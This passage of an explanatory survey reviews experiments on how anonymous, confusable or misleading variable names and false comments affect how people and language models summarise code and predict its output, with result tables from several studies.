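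Avidan and Feitelson concluded that misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones. In `abbreviateMiddle`, a variable that holds a number is called `targetSting`, a misspelling of "targetString". Another variable is called just `length`, and developers asked what it was the length of.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence, because only a handful of people read each version. For `replaceChars`, the researchers did not test for a difference, because half of the answers with the original names were wrong. The mistakes are more informative, because the developers thought aloud and the researchers could hear them conclude from the parameter names that the function did a string replacement, and stick to that conclusion. The researchers had not chosen the functions for their bad names and did not realise at first how bad some of them were. Six functions are too few to estimate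 how common such names are, but these came from popular, well-maintained libraries, so even careful programmers evidently write misleading names without noticing.

The developers in this experiment said that parameter names helped them more than local names in 79% of cases. Parameters appear at the top of a function and give the reader somewhere to start. Readers can also often work out what a local variable means from the line that computes it, while a parameter's value comes from outside the function.

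In a 1984 experiment that put names in direct conflict with code, Soloway and Ehrlich asked programmers to fill in a missing comparison sign. In one version, the code computed the minimum of some numbers but stored its running result in a variable called `max`. The only clue that it was looking for a minimum was that the variable started at a large number. Feitelson objects that this tests readers with a contradiction between a prominent name and an inconspicuous starting value. A programmer who chose the sign for a maximum had not necessarily misunderstood the code, since the starting value could equally have been the bug.

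### Predicting what a function returns

Output prediction avoids this ambiguity because it has one correct answer, whatever the author intended. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 undergraduate computer science students 12 such questions each, for 600 answers in total. The questions used 10 Python and 10 JavaScript functions, all shorter than 15 lines before any changes. The students had 75 minutes and could use pencil and paper, but had no tools to run the code. No student saw more than one version of the same function.

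Besides the original, there were versions with anonymous names, with misleading names, with altered control flow, and with both anonymous names and altered control flow. Control flow is the order in which a program's statements run. One alteration moved a simple comparison into a separate function that the code called indirectly.

| Version | All answers correct | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
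| Original | 40.46% (53 of 131) | 43.28% (29 of 67) | 37.50% (24 of 64) |
| Anonymous names | 38.68% (41 of 106) | 21.28% (10 of 47) | 52.54% (31 of 59) |
| Misleading names | 38.02% (46 of 121) | 26.23% (16 of 61) | 50.00% (30 of 60) |
| Altered control flow | 34.15% (42 of 123) | 25.81% (16 of 62) | 42.62% (26 of 61) |
| Anonymous names and altered control flow | 31.09% (37 of 119) | 15.87% (10 of 63) | 48.21% (27 of 56) |

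As Nguyen and colleagues report, these students were less accurate on every changed version, but the same may not be true of students in general. Anonymous names lowered overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, from a drop of about 14 points to a gain of about 11. For misleading names, the interval is from a drop of about 14 points to a gain of about 10. Even the 9.4-point drop in the last row is compatible with no effect. With around 120 answers per version, an experiment like this has a good chance of detecting a drop only if it is about 18 points or more. The overall figures therefore don't establish whether changing names lowers accuracy.

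The averages also combine opposite results. Anonymous names came with a drop of 22 points in JavaScript and a rise of 15 points in Python. By the same rough calculation, the interval for the JavaScript drop runs from 5 to 39 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The interval for the Python rise just includes zero. These calculations treat all answers as independent, although each student gave 12 and each language had only 10 functions. The table also allows many comparisons, and some will look striking by chance. Nguyen and colleagues call for more testing to confirm which gaps are reliable.

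The researchers suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to make hasty assumptions. For example, one function splits a sentence into a list of words. Students who read the original tended to give the right words but forget to write them as a list, and students who saw `var_bc5a` in place of `letter` did better. Their explanation is possible, but the two languages also differed in which functions the researchers happened to sample and in the tool that changed the code.

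The experiment probably understates the value of names, because even its "original" version changed the function's name. The researchers used a neutral name such as `myFunct` in every version except the one with misleading names, because a student who saw the name `bubblesort` could skip the code. The comparison between original and anonymous names therefore covers only the names inside the function.

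The misleading names were also fairly mild. The researchers took them at random from other people's code, drawing all the names in a function from one subject area. A function that computes a variant of the Fibonacci numbers became `smoothArea`, and its parameter `n` became `_lastNSecs`. These names are wrong but, unlike `smallest` for a function that returns the largest element, they do not suggest a particular wrong answer. So the small overall drop is little evidence that people can avoid being misled by a name that plausibly contradicts the code, which matters for any comparison of these students with language models.

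Many students also found the task too hard for names to make much difference. Students got about 60% of the answers wrong even on the original code. The correct answer for the Fibonacci variant was 927, and only one of the 12 students who saw it with original or misleading names got it right. Most of the others gave a small number such as 1, 5 or 12. Students who can't do the calculation with any names will fail on every version, so the measured difference between versions is smaller than it would be with stronger readers.

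The students' times changed more clearly than their accuracy. They spent an average of 140 seconds on an original function and about a minute longer on a changed one. With misleading names, correct answers took longer than wrong ones in both languages, whereas correct answers tended to be quicker for most other versions. Nguyen and colleagues infer that quick readers trusted the false names and slower readers traced the code. This is plausible, but quick answers can also be guesses or a sign of skill. Wrong answers that matched what the names suggest would be better evidence, but the small numbers that students gave for the Fibonacci variant have no obvious connection with smoothing an area.

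### Why the choice of task matters

The time programmers take to understand code and the mistakes they make can have different causes. Feitelson cites an experiment by Ajami and others in which loops that count down took programmers slightly longer to understand than loops that count up, while loops with an unusual start or end caused more mistakes. The suggested explanation is that more difficult code takes longer to understand, while code that departs further from what readers expect causes more mistakes.

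Names fit this account fairly well. Anonymous names make code harder to understand without suggesting anything false. In the experiments on library functions and on the two Java programs, readers without meaningful names mostly needed more time to explain the code or answer questions about it. Everyone who explained a library function wrongly had the original names, and two of them had reached their answer through a false expectation. The account is incomplete, though, because random names also reduced the number of correct changes to the Java programs, and anonymous names may have lowered accuracy on the JavaScript functions.

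The task affects the result too. A reader can predict output by following the instructions one by one, which Feitelson classes as a lower level of understanding than grasping what the code is for. With the faulty list-joining function, a reader who does this will get `[1, 2, 4, 0]` without realising that the function should join two lists. To recognise that output as a defect, the reader has to know the function's purpose. A name such as `ConcatLists` provides this information, as the comments did in that experiment.

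Differences between tasks may also help explain why the results of the two sets of obfuscation experiments seem to conflict over which kind of obfuscation does the most harm. The undergraduates were less accurate overall with altered control flow than with anonymous names, though the difference was not reliable, while the students who attacked the Java programs had more trouble with random names than with fake branches. Tracing a short function depends on following the order of its statements, while finding and changing one feature in a thousand lines depends more on clues about where to look. But the experiments also differed in how they altered the control flow and in whether students could run the code. None of them gave the same people both tasks on the same functions, so the effect of the task remains uncertain.

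Programmers who are predicting a program's output can avoid being misled by a false name if they trace the code carefully. When they are looking for defects, they may trace it just as carefully and still mistake the mismatch between the name and what the code does for a bug, even though the code is correct.

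## What does it show when a model does worse without names?

Le and colleagues predicted that losing the names should mainly hurt a capable model's summaries of programs, not its predictions of their output. They tested this on Python programs from two public collections. ClassEval contains classes, which bundle related data and functions, and resembles ordinary software, while LiveCodeBench contains solutions to competition problems. The median variable name is about eight characters long in ClassEval and two in LiveCodeBench, where names like `a` and `n` are normal, so renaming removes much more from ClassEval.

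The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since superseded all of them.

### Summaries of what code is for

Each model summarised the programs with their original names and again after renaming. GPT-4o compared every summary with a reference summary and rated from 1 to 5 how well it captured the code's intent, behaviour and algorithm, and how faithful and clear it was. Le and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

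| Programs | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, single methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

One of the ClassEval programs is a Minesweeper game. When the code included names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`, GPT-4o recognised the game and explained how a player wins. Without those names, GPT-4o gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and never mentioned a game. Such a summary can be entirely accurate and still get a low rating because it misses the program's purpose.

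On the competition code, every score changed by less than six points. One function in that code works inwards from both ends of a word and replaces both letters in each pair with whichever comes first in the alphabet, so "race" becomes "eaae". The models' summaries said that it makes a palindrome, a word that reads the same in both directions, whether or not Le and colleagues had renamed the variables. A reader can see this from the loop, whereas Minesweeper is a concept from outside the program.

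Lost information about intent therefore explains the general pattern well, but not all of GPT-4o's loss. The four models scored within two points of each other on whole classes before the same names were removed for each, yet DeepSeek V3 then fell by 11 points and GPT-4o by almost 29. DeepSeek V3's score of 76.7 shows that the renamed code still contained enough information for summaries of that quality, unless the model recognised the programs from its training data. If it didn't, missing information would account for only about 11 points of GPT-4o's loss, and the rest would come from GPT-4o's failure to infer what it could from the renamed code. GPT-4o also graded its own summaries, so comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons between two versions of the same program.

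### Predictions of what code returns

Le and colleagues kept only the more complicated programs for output prediction. They measured complexity by counting the independent routes through a program, which increase with each branch and loop. This left 37 programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. Each model tried every program five times.

They replaced the names with four kinds of substitutes: anonymous names such as `var1`, misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds, confusable names made of long strings of similar-looking characters, and medical names such as `adrenaline_fd` and `glucagon_d6`. The medical names had nothing to do with the code, so they suggested a wrong subject but no particular wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

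| Programs and model | Original | Anonymous | Confusable | Medical | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval (37)** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| **LiveCodeBench (96)** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
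| Qwen3-Coder | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Le and colleagues conclude that results on behaviour stayed "largely invariant" except where names are "semantically active". But in their table, 31 of the 32 scores after renaming are below the original, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the reductions as consistent, which fits the data better.

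Many of the ClassEval losses are small enough to be due to chance, since each program is worth 2.7 points and a five-point loss is only about two programs. The largest LiveCodeBench losses are harder to attribute to chance. Llama 4 Maverick's drop of almost 24 points with confusable names equals about 23 of the 96 programs.

These losses need a different explanation from the poorer summaries. The models saw the input and the whole class or function, which together determine the answer, so the names could add no information about it.

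### Lost help for a limited reasoner

Names can still save a reader work. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the output of a Java program that calls a method named `binomialCoefficient` with the values 3 and 2. The model recognised the formula for the number of ways to choose two things from three, and answered 3. The researchers then replaced the method's name and added irrelevant code. The model worked through the branches and the loop step by step and again got 3. A model that recalls formulas more reliably than it traces loops will score lower when it has to trace, even though it has all the information it needs.

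If this is why scores fall, giving models more room to reason should reduce the loss. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) report evidence of this in *CodeCrash*. They combined three changes that don't affect what the code does: anonymous names, needlessly complicated conditions and irrelevant code. Across 17 models, all now old, these changes together lowered scores by an average of 24.6% from their original level when the models had to answer immediately, and by 14.6% when they could work step by step.

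Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. None lost even two percentage points on either of the study's two sets of programs. The experiment doesn't separate renaming from the other two changes, but renaming could have hurt these models' performance much only if the other changes improved it, which seems unlikely.

Rong and colleagues tried to help models in another way, by changing which parts of the program they attended to. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it writes each new token, it gives every earlier token *k* an attention weight *A*(*k*), which controls how much that token contributes. The researchers used a separate tool to find the parts of a program that both depend on the input and can affect the output. From this they gave each token a relevance *p*(*k*)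 and adjusted some of the model's attention weights:

*A′*(*k*) = *A*(*k*) · (*p*(*k*) + *ε*)^*β* / Σ_*j* *A*(*j*) · (*p*(*j*) + *ε*)^*β*.

Here *β* sets the strength of the adjustment and *ε* is a very small constant. Suppose there are only two tokens, an irrelevant one with weight 0.8 and relevance 0.1, and a relevant one with weight 0.2 and relevance 0.9. With *β* = 1, the new weights are about 0.31 and 0.69, and the names are still hidden.

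On HumanEval-X, a set of Java programs, renaming alone reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 76.5% to 40.2%, and adjusting the model's attention raised it to 78.3%. On a second set, CruxEval-X, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 74.5% and then rose to 85.5%. So the model could answer most of these questions without meaningful names once it had help finding the relevant code. However, that help came from a program analyser and might also have raised accuracy on the original programs. The 40.2% is also below the 50% expected from random guessing, since the questions were true-or-false. Renaming must therefore have done more than make the programs hard to follow, either by pushing the model towards the wrong answer or by making it give unusable ones.

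*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) offers another reason to think that models can get information from the code itself. The researchers used classifiers to read a variable's role, such as stepping through a list, from a model's internal activity. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the researchers gave the variables neutral names, a classifier that saw only the names fell from 0.60 to 0.49, while those that read the model's internal activity fell by less than 0.02, to about 0.88. The rest of the program kept its names and comments, which may have helped. A model may also represent a variable's role without using it to predict an output.

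Shen and colleagues found that names had less effect on a model's judgment of a variable's type when nearby code determined the type. This fits the idea that names matter most when the answer is hard to work out without them.

### Lost access to memorised answers

A model may have seen a public test program and its expected output during training. It could then give the right answer from memory without following the code, and the names could trigger that memory.

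Le and colleagues looked for this by having GPT-4o write new inputs that led to different outputs, then counting how often a model still gave the old input's output. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true and false, because matches would often occur by chance. If `largest` had originally come with the list `[4, 9, 2]` and the new list were `[4, 5, 2]`, an answer of 9 would be suspicious, since 9 isn't in the new list.

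On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 programs with the original names, five with confusable names and two with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick's count fell from nine to five and three, respectively. DeepSeek V3 gave no old outputs on LiveCodeBench, and the check found almost none on ClassEval. Names seem to help some models retrieve memorised outputs. Some matches could be ordinary mistakes that happened to give the old answer, but that wouldn't explain why matches became rarer when only the names changed.

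But the loss of memorised answers does not explain most of the lower accuracy in the table. Misleading names did more than confusable ones to stop GPT-4o from giving old outputs, yet they reduced its LiveCodeBench accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with 14.2 for confusable names. Llama 4 Maverick shows the same mismatch, with losses of 4.7 and 23.8 points. This check detected no memorised LiveCodeBench answers in DeepSeek V3, yet its accuracy still fell by 7.5 points with confusable names. A model that can't retrieve an answer may still work it out, as GPT-4o presumably did when the names were misleading.

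Memory can also help less directly. A model that has seen thousands of sorting routines can guess what the next one returns without having seen that exact program. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that models rely heavily on such pattern matching in existing tests of code understanding. Its own test, SemTrace, uses unpredictable operations so that familiarity helps less. As the relevant code moved towards the middle of a long input, median accuracy dropped by 93% on SemTrace and 53% on CRUXEval, a widely used set of short Python functions. Changing the inputs, as Le and colleagues did, would not detect such guesses, because they can be correct for new inputs too.

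### Trouble with the replacement strings

Renaming a variable removes one string and puts another in its place, and the new string can cause problems of its own.

To follow a program, a reader has to connect each use of a variable with the line that last gave it a value. If a program sets `a = 5` and then `b = a`, finding the value of `b` means going back to `a`. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) examined how a network of the type behind language models does this in artificial 17-line programs. By intervening on the network's internal activity, the researchers found that it used part of its internal state as memory and that specialised attention components carried values between positions in the text. The network was trained only on such programs, so large general models may work differently. Still, any method that matches occurrences of a name should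 have more trouble when several names look nearly the same.

Neither anonymous nor confusable names indicate what a symbol is for, so lost meaning can't explain a difference in scores between them. On LiveCodeBench, all four models did worst with confusable names, scoring between six and nine points lower than with anonymous ones, which suggests that they had difficulty keeping the symbols apart.

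On the same programs, misleading names often lowered scores only slightly, by 0.6 to 5.5 points. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick even scored higher with misleading names than with anonymous ones. One possible reason is that ordinary words are easier to tell apart than `var1` and `var2`, which differ by one character. The medical names also have irrelevant meanings, but they end in arbitrary suffixes, and on LiveCodeBench they lowered the scores of every model except DeepSeek V3 by about ten points or more.

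The ClassEval results are less consistent. Confusable names lowered the scores of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick much more than anonymous names did, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder did slightly better with confusable names. With only 37 programs, this could be chance or a real difference between models. Still, the results suggest that testing with only one set of replacement names can give the wrong impression of how much a model depends on meaning. For example, Rong and colleagues' renaming turned `binomialCoefficient` into a jumble of zeros, ones and similar-looking letters, which may partly explain the very low score of 40.2%.

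### Newer models

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on CRUXEval, including some much newer than GPT-4o. They replaced the identifiers with names drawn at random from 50 popular Python projects, choosing common names more often, so the new names were ordinary words probably unrelated to the program. They also tried restructuring the code without changing its behaviour, changing only the program's input, and changing the instructions in the prompt. The figures for their three proprietary models are percentages of correct answers.

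| Model | Original | New names | Restructured code | New inputs | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

The last two columns cover 684 of the programs, on which the models' original scores were almost the same.

Renaming made no significant difference to Gemini 3 Pro's score. GPT-5.2 lost more than 23 points, but it lost about as many when the names stayed the same and only the input or the instructions changed, so the drop is weak evidence that it relies on names in particular. Its near-perfect score seems to have depended on having the original program, input and instructions together.

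That would make sense if the model had memorised much of the published test. With the original instructions, GPT-5.2 scored almost 20 points higher on the original inputs than on new ones. With the new instructions, which told it to keep track of types and report errors, it scored 76% on both. Spiess and colleagues did not test whether memorisation was the cause. They found that in about 4% of the cases GPT-5.2 had previously got right, the new instructions led it to predict errors that don't occur. They say the cause of its other new mistakes is unclear. They ran the models at default settings and acknowledge that other settings might change the results.

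Among the other 13 models, most of them small, renaming lowered scores by an average of 2.8 points. This is only partly reassuring, because CRUXEval has few informative names to remove. Every function in it is already called `f`. Lam and colleagues had found that anonymous names lowered their 17 models' scores by an average of 2.4 points on CRUXEval but 8.2 on LiveCodeBench, where functions have meaningful names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 1.7 and 16.8 points, respectively. A small drop on CRUXEval therefore doesn't show that a model would do well on code whose informative names had been removed.

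OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and both it and Gemini 3 Pro have successors. Nobody appears to have published results on how well the leading models released in 2026 predict a program's output after renaming. The successors may have improved over GPT-4o as much as Gemini 3 Pro seems to have, or some may have the same weakness as GPT-5.2.

### What a drop justifies concluding

We should expect any reader to do worse on questions about intent without names, so if a model's summaries get worse, that isn't by itself evidence that the model can't understand code. It becomes evidence when another reader does much better on the same program with the names removed, as DeepSeek V3 did compared with GPT-4o.

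When the code alone determines the answer, a drop in the model's score can't be due to missing information. The model may have failed to complete the reasoning, relied on a memorised answer or lost track of the new symbols, and comparing scores before and after renaming doesn't distinguish between these. To find out which it was, an experimenter has to vary something else as well, such as the time the model has to reason, the inputs or the replacement strings. Even without those tests, the drop is enough to conclude that the model's score on well-named programs overstates how accurate it will be on programs renamed in the same way.

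## Do models follow the name or the code when the two conflict?

A misleading name makes a model's error easier to explain because it suggests a particular wrong answer, whereas the cause of an error on code with anonymous names is rarely clear. Suppose a function called `smallest` returns the largest element of a list. If a model predicts that it returns 2 for `[4, 9, 2]`, the model probably took the answer from the name.

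One prediction of 2 doesn't prove that the model followed the name, since 2 is also the last element of the list and the model could have reached it through a mistake in tracing the loop. The experimenter has to compare how often the model predicts 2 with anonymous names and with the name `smallest`. If the share rises from 1% to 24%, the false name accounts for the 23-point increase. Le and colleagues found that misleading names often lowered accuracy only slightly, but accuracy scores don't show how many of the wrong answers were the ones the names suggested.

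Removing a name can affect a model very differently from replacing it with a false one. A model that reads code well may perform just as well without names, yet make mistakes when a false name suggests an easier answer.

### Names borrowed from another program

Shen and colleagues designed Face/Off to measure this kind of shift. They take the misleading names from a second program, the donor, which they pick at random. They match identifiers by kind and order of appearance, so the donor's function name replaces the original's, its first parameter name replaces the original's first parameter name, and so on. The donor has its own description, so they can check whether a model's answers move towards that description in particular. They did not check that the two programs differed in meaning, so some borrowed names may fit the original program by accident.

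In the main tests, each model received four versions of the same 600 functions: one with these misleading names, one with the original names, one with anonymous names, and one with near-synonyms of the originals. The functions came from CodeSearchNet, a public collection that pairs functions with their documentation.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was tested on whether a description matched a function. It accepted the correct description for 76.5% of functions with their original names, 69.3% with near-synonyms, 59.5% with anonymous names and 39.2% with misleading ones. The rejections with misleading names are hard to interpret, because the model may have relied on the false name, or it may have detected that the name and the code disagree and treated no description as a match.

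The researchers therefore asked the models to choose between two descriptions, the correct one and the donor's. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

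Every wrong choice here is the donor's description. GPT-4o-mini chose it about 1% of the time with anonymous names and 24% of the time with the donor's names. Missing information can't explain the difference, because the original names were missing in both cases. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 show the same pattern. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the four models, also lost much accuracy when the names were anonymous.

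These three models still chose the correct description about three times in four, even though every name they could check against the code was false. The names strongly influenced their answers but usually didn't lead them to the wrong one.

The anonymous versions still contained some helpful names. Face/Off doesn't change names from outside the function, such as those of library routines, and a call to a routine for reading web pages reveals a good deal about a function's purpose. When Shen and colleagues moved these outside names away from where the function uses them, accuracy on the yes-or-no test fell by another two to four points. So the near-perfect scores with anonymous names don't show that the models worked out each function's purpose from its operations. In the misleading versions, the borrowed names conflicted with the code and with any outside names that remained.

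### Summaries and unfinished programs

In two further tests, the models wrote text or code instead of choosing an answer. In the first, they summarised each function in a sentence, and the researchers measured how much the wording overlapped with the original documentation. GPT-4o-mini scored 17.8 out of 100 with the original names, 14.4 with anonymous names and 13.7 with misleading ones. When the names were misleading, the summaries overlapped more with the documentation of the function those names came from than with that of an unrelated function, but they overlapped most with the correct documentation.

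This is weaker evidence than the choice between descriptions, because the measure counts shared words. A summary that describes the operations correctly but uses the borrowed variable names will share more words with the donor's documentation. The measure also depends little on understanding. When the researchers shuffled all the words and symbols in each function, GPT-3.5-turbo still scored 15.0, the same as on intact code with anonymous names.

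Shen and colleagues also changed one identifier at a time. Changing the function's name made the summaries worse than changing a parameter's name, and changing a local variable's name had the least effect. This was true even though the function's name appeared only 1.1 times on average and a parameter's name appeared 3.3 times. A function's name often describes the whole function, so a false one can affect the whole summary.

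In the second test, the models had to finish a function after seeing only its start. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 finished 86.2% of the functions correctly with the original names, 89.4% with anonymous names and 57.5% with misleading ones. All four models did better with anonymous names than with near-synonyms, so even a slightly wrong name may hurt performance more than an anonymous one.

In one example, the original function computes the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of a set of numbers from their average. GPT-3.5-turbo finished it correctly when the names were anonymous. When the function was called `even_odd_count` and its first line stored the average in `even_count`, the model wrote code that counts even and odd numbers and returns the difference between the counts.

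This was less clearly a mistake. Someone who asks for the rest of a function wants code that serves its purpose, and the name is legitimate evidence of that purpose. The first line, which computes an average, conflicts with the name `even_odd_count`, but a programmer might reasonably decide that the line was wrong. The test counts an answer as correct only if it does what the original function did, which the model had no way to look up.

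### When nearby code settles the answer

Shen and colleagues added a test in which the name should hardly matter. They chose 317 variables, drawn from 217 projects, whose type, such as a whole number, text or a list, was clear from nearby code. For instance, if a program sets `v0 = []`, the variable holds a list whatever its name is. The models had to pick each variable's type from 15 options. Each variable appeared with its original name, with an anonymous one, and with a real name that usually belongs to a different type.

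| Model | Original name | Anonymous name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6 | 79.5 | 84.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.5 | 88.3 | 89.0 |

The changes from the original ranged from a loss of 3.2 percentage points to a gain of 2.2, and none was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini did better with misleading names than with anonymous ones, whereas a model that always followed names would be expected to do worse.

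Models therefore do not follow false names in every task. Shen and colleagues treat this as a limit on their main finding and explain that names matter less when the local code is enough to settle the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini could also choose between two descriptions almost perfectly without the original names, yet misleading names still lowered its score on that test by 23 points. Two other differences between the tests may matter. The type test changed one name and left the rest intact, whereas the description test changed every name it could, so the false names reinforced one another. A name also gives less information about a variable's type than about a function's purpose, so a model has less reason to use it for questions about types.

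### Warnings and retraining

If models simply don't expect false names, a warning should help. Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of warning in the summary test. One showed models examples of misleadingly named functions with correct summaries. The other told models that the names might have been altered and instructed them to replace every name with an anonymous one before answering.

Both methods raised some of the scores on misleading names without closing the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, even the best result stayed below the score for code that actually had anonymous names. A model that renamed the code faithfully and then read only the renamed version should have matched that score. The models may have renamed the code badly, or the false names, still in the prompt, may have kept influencing the summary.

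The researchers instead gave three smaller models additional training on summaries. One training set kept the programs' original names, a second used anonymous names, and a third mixed the two equally. The scores again measure overlap with the original documentation.

| Model and training programs | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
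| CodeT5, anonymous | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| CodeT5, mixture | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| CodeBERT, original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| CodeBERT, anonymous | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| CodeBERT, mixture | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, anonymous | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, mixture | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

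Training on code with anonymous names improved every model's scores on code with misleading names but lowered them on ordinary code. CodeT5 gained 3.3 points with misleading names and lost 1.8 on ordinary code. If a user's programs were a mix of the two, this training would raise CodeT5's average score only if more than about 35% of them had misleading names.

The mixture looks like a better trade-off, since CodeT5 and CodeBERT kept nearly all of their scores on ordinary code and all three models improved on code with anonymous names. But it raised scores on code with misleading names by less than one point, so learning to work without names evidently didn't make the models rely less on names that are present. Nobody trained these models on misleading names because, as Shen and colleagues explain, names from random donors don't form a stable pattern to learn from.

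### What a forced choice leaves out

Shen and colleagues call the pattern "lexical overemphasis", meaning that names influence the models more than they should when the program's structure stays the same. The choice between two descriptions supports this well for the models in the study. It is uncertain how far this applies to current models, because the four larger models all date from 2024 or earlier and none was trained to reason at length before answering.

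In this design, the models also had to choose one description or the other and could not report that the names and the code disagreed. A model that detected the conflict but chose wrong gets the same score as one that ignored the code.

The wrong choices could also be defended, because documentation states what a function is for and the text alone can't show whether the name or the code is mistaken. This defence is weaker here than for `smallest`, where one mistyped sign could turn a minimum into a maximum. No such slip turns a function that handles invoices into one that reads dates. When all the names belong to another subject and the code is coherent, the code is the better guide to what the programmer was doing.

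Models may not reliably become less confident when a name conflicts with the code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that disruption around misleading names increased the errors that models made with high confidence.

### False comments and false hints

In CodeCrash, Lam and colleagues tested false comments with output prediction, where the programmer's intent doesn't affect the answer. They removed any existing comments from 1,279 questions, 800 based on CRUXEval and 479 on LiveCodeBench. They then had GPT-4o write false comments, which they checked by hand.

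These came in three forms. The first was a comment that misdescribed part of the code, such as a loop, a condition or a return statement. The second was the same kind of false statement in a `print` instruction, which displays a message when the program runs but doesn't change what the program returns. The third was a hint, a plausible but wrong comment about the program's result. In `largest`, a false comment might say that the loop has no effect, and a false hint might say that the function returns the last element.

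When 17 models had to answer immediately, false comments lowered their accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points, false messages by 13.3 and false hints by 11.1. Replacing all the names with anonymous ones had lowered the same models' accuracy by 4.6 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the original programs in this experiment had names but no comments, so one change removed a true cue while the others added a false cue of a different kind. But it fits the results of Face/Off, where contradictory cues also did more harm than missing ones.

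The averages hide large differences between models. On LiveCodeBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 points with false comments and 13 with false hints, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 with comments and 32 with hints. How these two models rank in a test with one kind of false text would therefore depend on the kind used.

In the final version of their paper, Lam and colleagues report that models lost 23.2% of their original score overall, or 13.8% when they worked step by step. Changes to the code's structure make up half the weight in those averages, so they don't measure the effect of false text alone. Working step by step reduced the relative loss from false hints from about 20% to 6%, but the loss from false comments fell only from 24% to 15%, and the loss from false printed messages only from 24% to 20%. One possible reason is that a model can check a hint about the result against the result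 it has worked out, whereas a false statement about a loop can cause errors in the working itself. Lam and colleagues observed that models often included the printed messages in their reasoning.

They also told three models to ignore the comments. This made almost no difference when the models answered LiveCodeBench questions without reasoning first. With false comments, GPT-4o scored 45.7% without the instruction and 45.9% with it, compared with 64.5% on the original programs. The instruction helped more when the models could reason. DeepSeek V3 improved from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below its 92.1% on the original programs. As with the warnings in Face/Off, the instruction did not fully cancel the influence of the misleading text.

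A steady score can also be misleading, because models can use false comments without scoring worse. In a reversed version of the task, models had to find an input that would produce a given output. When they answered immediately, they did about 4% better on average with false comments than without them. Many of these questions have several correct answers, and the false comments led models to skip parts of the code and settle on a simple input that happened to work.

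### How reasoning models handle the conflict

Lam and colleagues gave the same false text to the three reasoning models they tested, running o3-mini at low and high effort. These are the results on LiveCodeBench, with reasoning length measured in tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, false comments | Accuracy, false hints | Average tokens, original → false hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
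| o3-mini, low effort | 98.96 | 86.64 | 79.34 | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.00 | 94.36 | 71.61 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.79 | 97.08 | 99.16 | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 98.96 | 94.37 | 97.92 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

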